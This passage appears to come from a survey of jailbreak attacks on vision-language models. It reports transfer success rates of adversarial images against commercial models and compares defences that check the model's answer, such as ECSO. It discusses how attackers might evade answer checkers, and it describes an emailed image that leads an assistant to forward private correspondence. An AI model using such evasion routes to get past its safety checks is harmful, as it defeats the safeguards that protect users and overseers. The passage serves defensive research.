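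Two other studies report similar or higher rates. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images optimized on Qwen-VL with changes of up to 32/255 succeeded in 17.0% of attempts on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results depended heavily on the requests, and the rate on Gemini was 58.7% for one list of harmful requests and 11.4% for another.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent success rates. Its images succeeded on 84.0% of requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model used to optimize them. On two commercial models from 2026, they succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the method also learns from the target's responses, it isn't pure transfer, and an operator has some chance to notice the attacker.

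These averages include requests for financial, legal and health advice, which Cui and colleagues left out of one of their tests because answering them isn't always harmful. On GPT-5.6, the rate was 59.8% for financial advice but 20.6% for illegal activity. Even 20.6% is too high for an operator to rely on secrecy alone. Hiding the model seems to make image attacks fail much more often, but this protection has shrunk since 2024.

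### Checking the answer instead of the input

Most of the detectors described so far examine the input, where a suffix and an altered image have almost nothing in common. The model's answer is text in both cases, and a jailbreak succeeds only if that answer contains the harmful content. A single check on answers can therefore cover both attacks, along with handwritten jailbreaks and requests written inside an image.

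A check that reads only the model's answer never receives the adversarial suffix or image. To evade it, the attacker has to make the model write something harmful and useful that the checker classifies as harmless. This requires much closer control of the model than getting it to begin its answer by agreeing.

The comparison by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues includes a defence of this kind, called ECSO. It evaluates the VLM's response and, when necessary, converts the picture into a text description so that the language model's safety training can work as it does on text. On Qwen3-VL-8B, ECSO lowered the ASR from 57.7% to 31.3% for image attacks and from 53.1% to 29.9% for text attacks. The relative reductions are nearly equal, at 46% and 44%.

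The similar reductions fit the argument but don't prove it. In the same study, the classifier that scores the prompt also did about equally well on both kinds of attack, probably because both rely on examples of harmful requests. ECSO's results also combine the effects of checking the answer and replacing the picture. ECSO barely helped against FigStep on this model, where the ASR fell from 15.0% to 14.0%, although it fell from 28.0% to 18.5% on the smallest Qwen model.

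ECSO lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks of harmless tasks from 72.1 to 69.7, the largest drop among the five defences compared. Any check on answers also takes time, because the model has to write at least part of an answer first. A service can hold the text back until the check is finished, or show it immediately and risk having to withdraw it after the user has read some of it.

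Anthropic's two-stage system shows that checking answers doesn't have to take much computation. It examines the whole conversation, not just the answer. This helps a checker recognize answers that are harmful only in context, but it also means the attacker's suffix or image can affect the verdict.

It is less clear how well answer checks resist an attacker who targets them. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested their detector-aware attack on their own defence but not on ECSO. An attacker who can run the checker could search for answers that it misjudges, but would have to get the model to write them.

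Answer checks are also better suited to catching malicious users than planted attacks. If an image in an email makes an assistant forward someone's private correspondence, the forwarded message may contain nothing that a safety policy forbids. To catch this, a check would have to compare the assistant's actions with the user's request.
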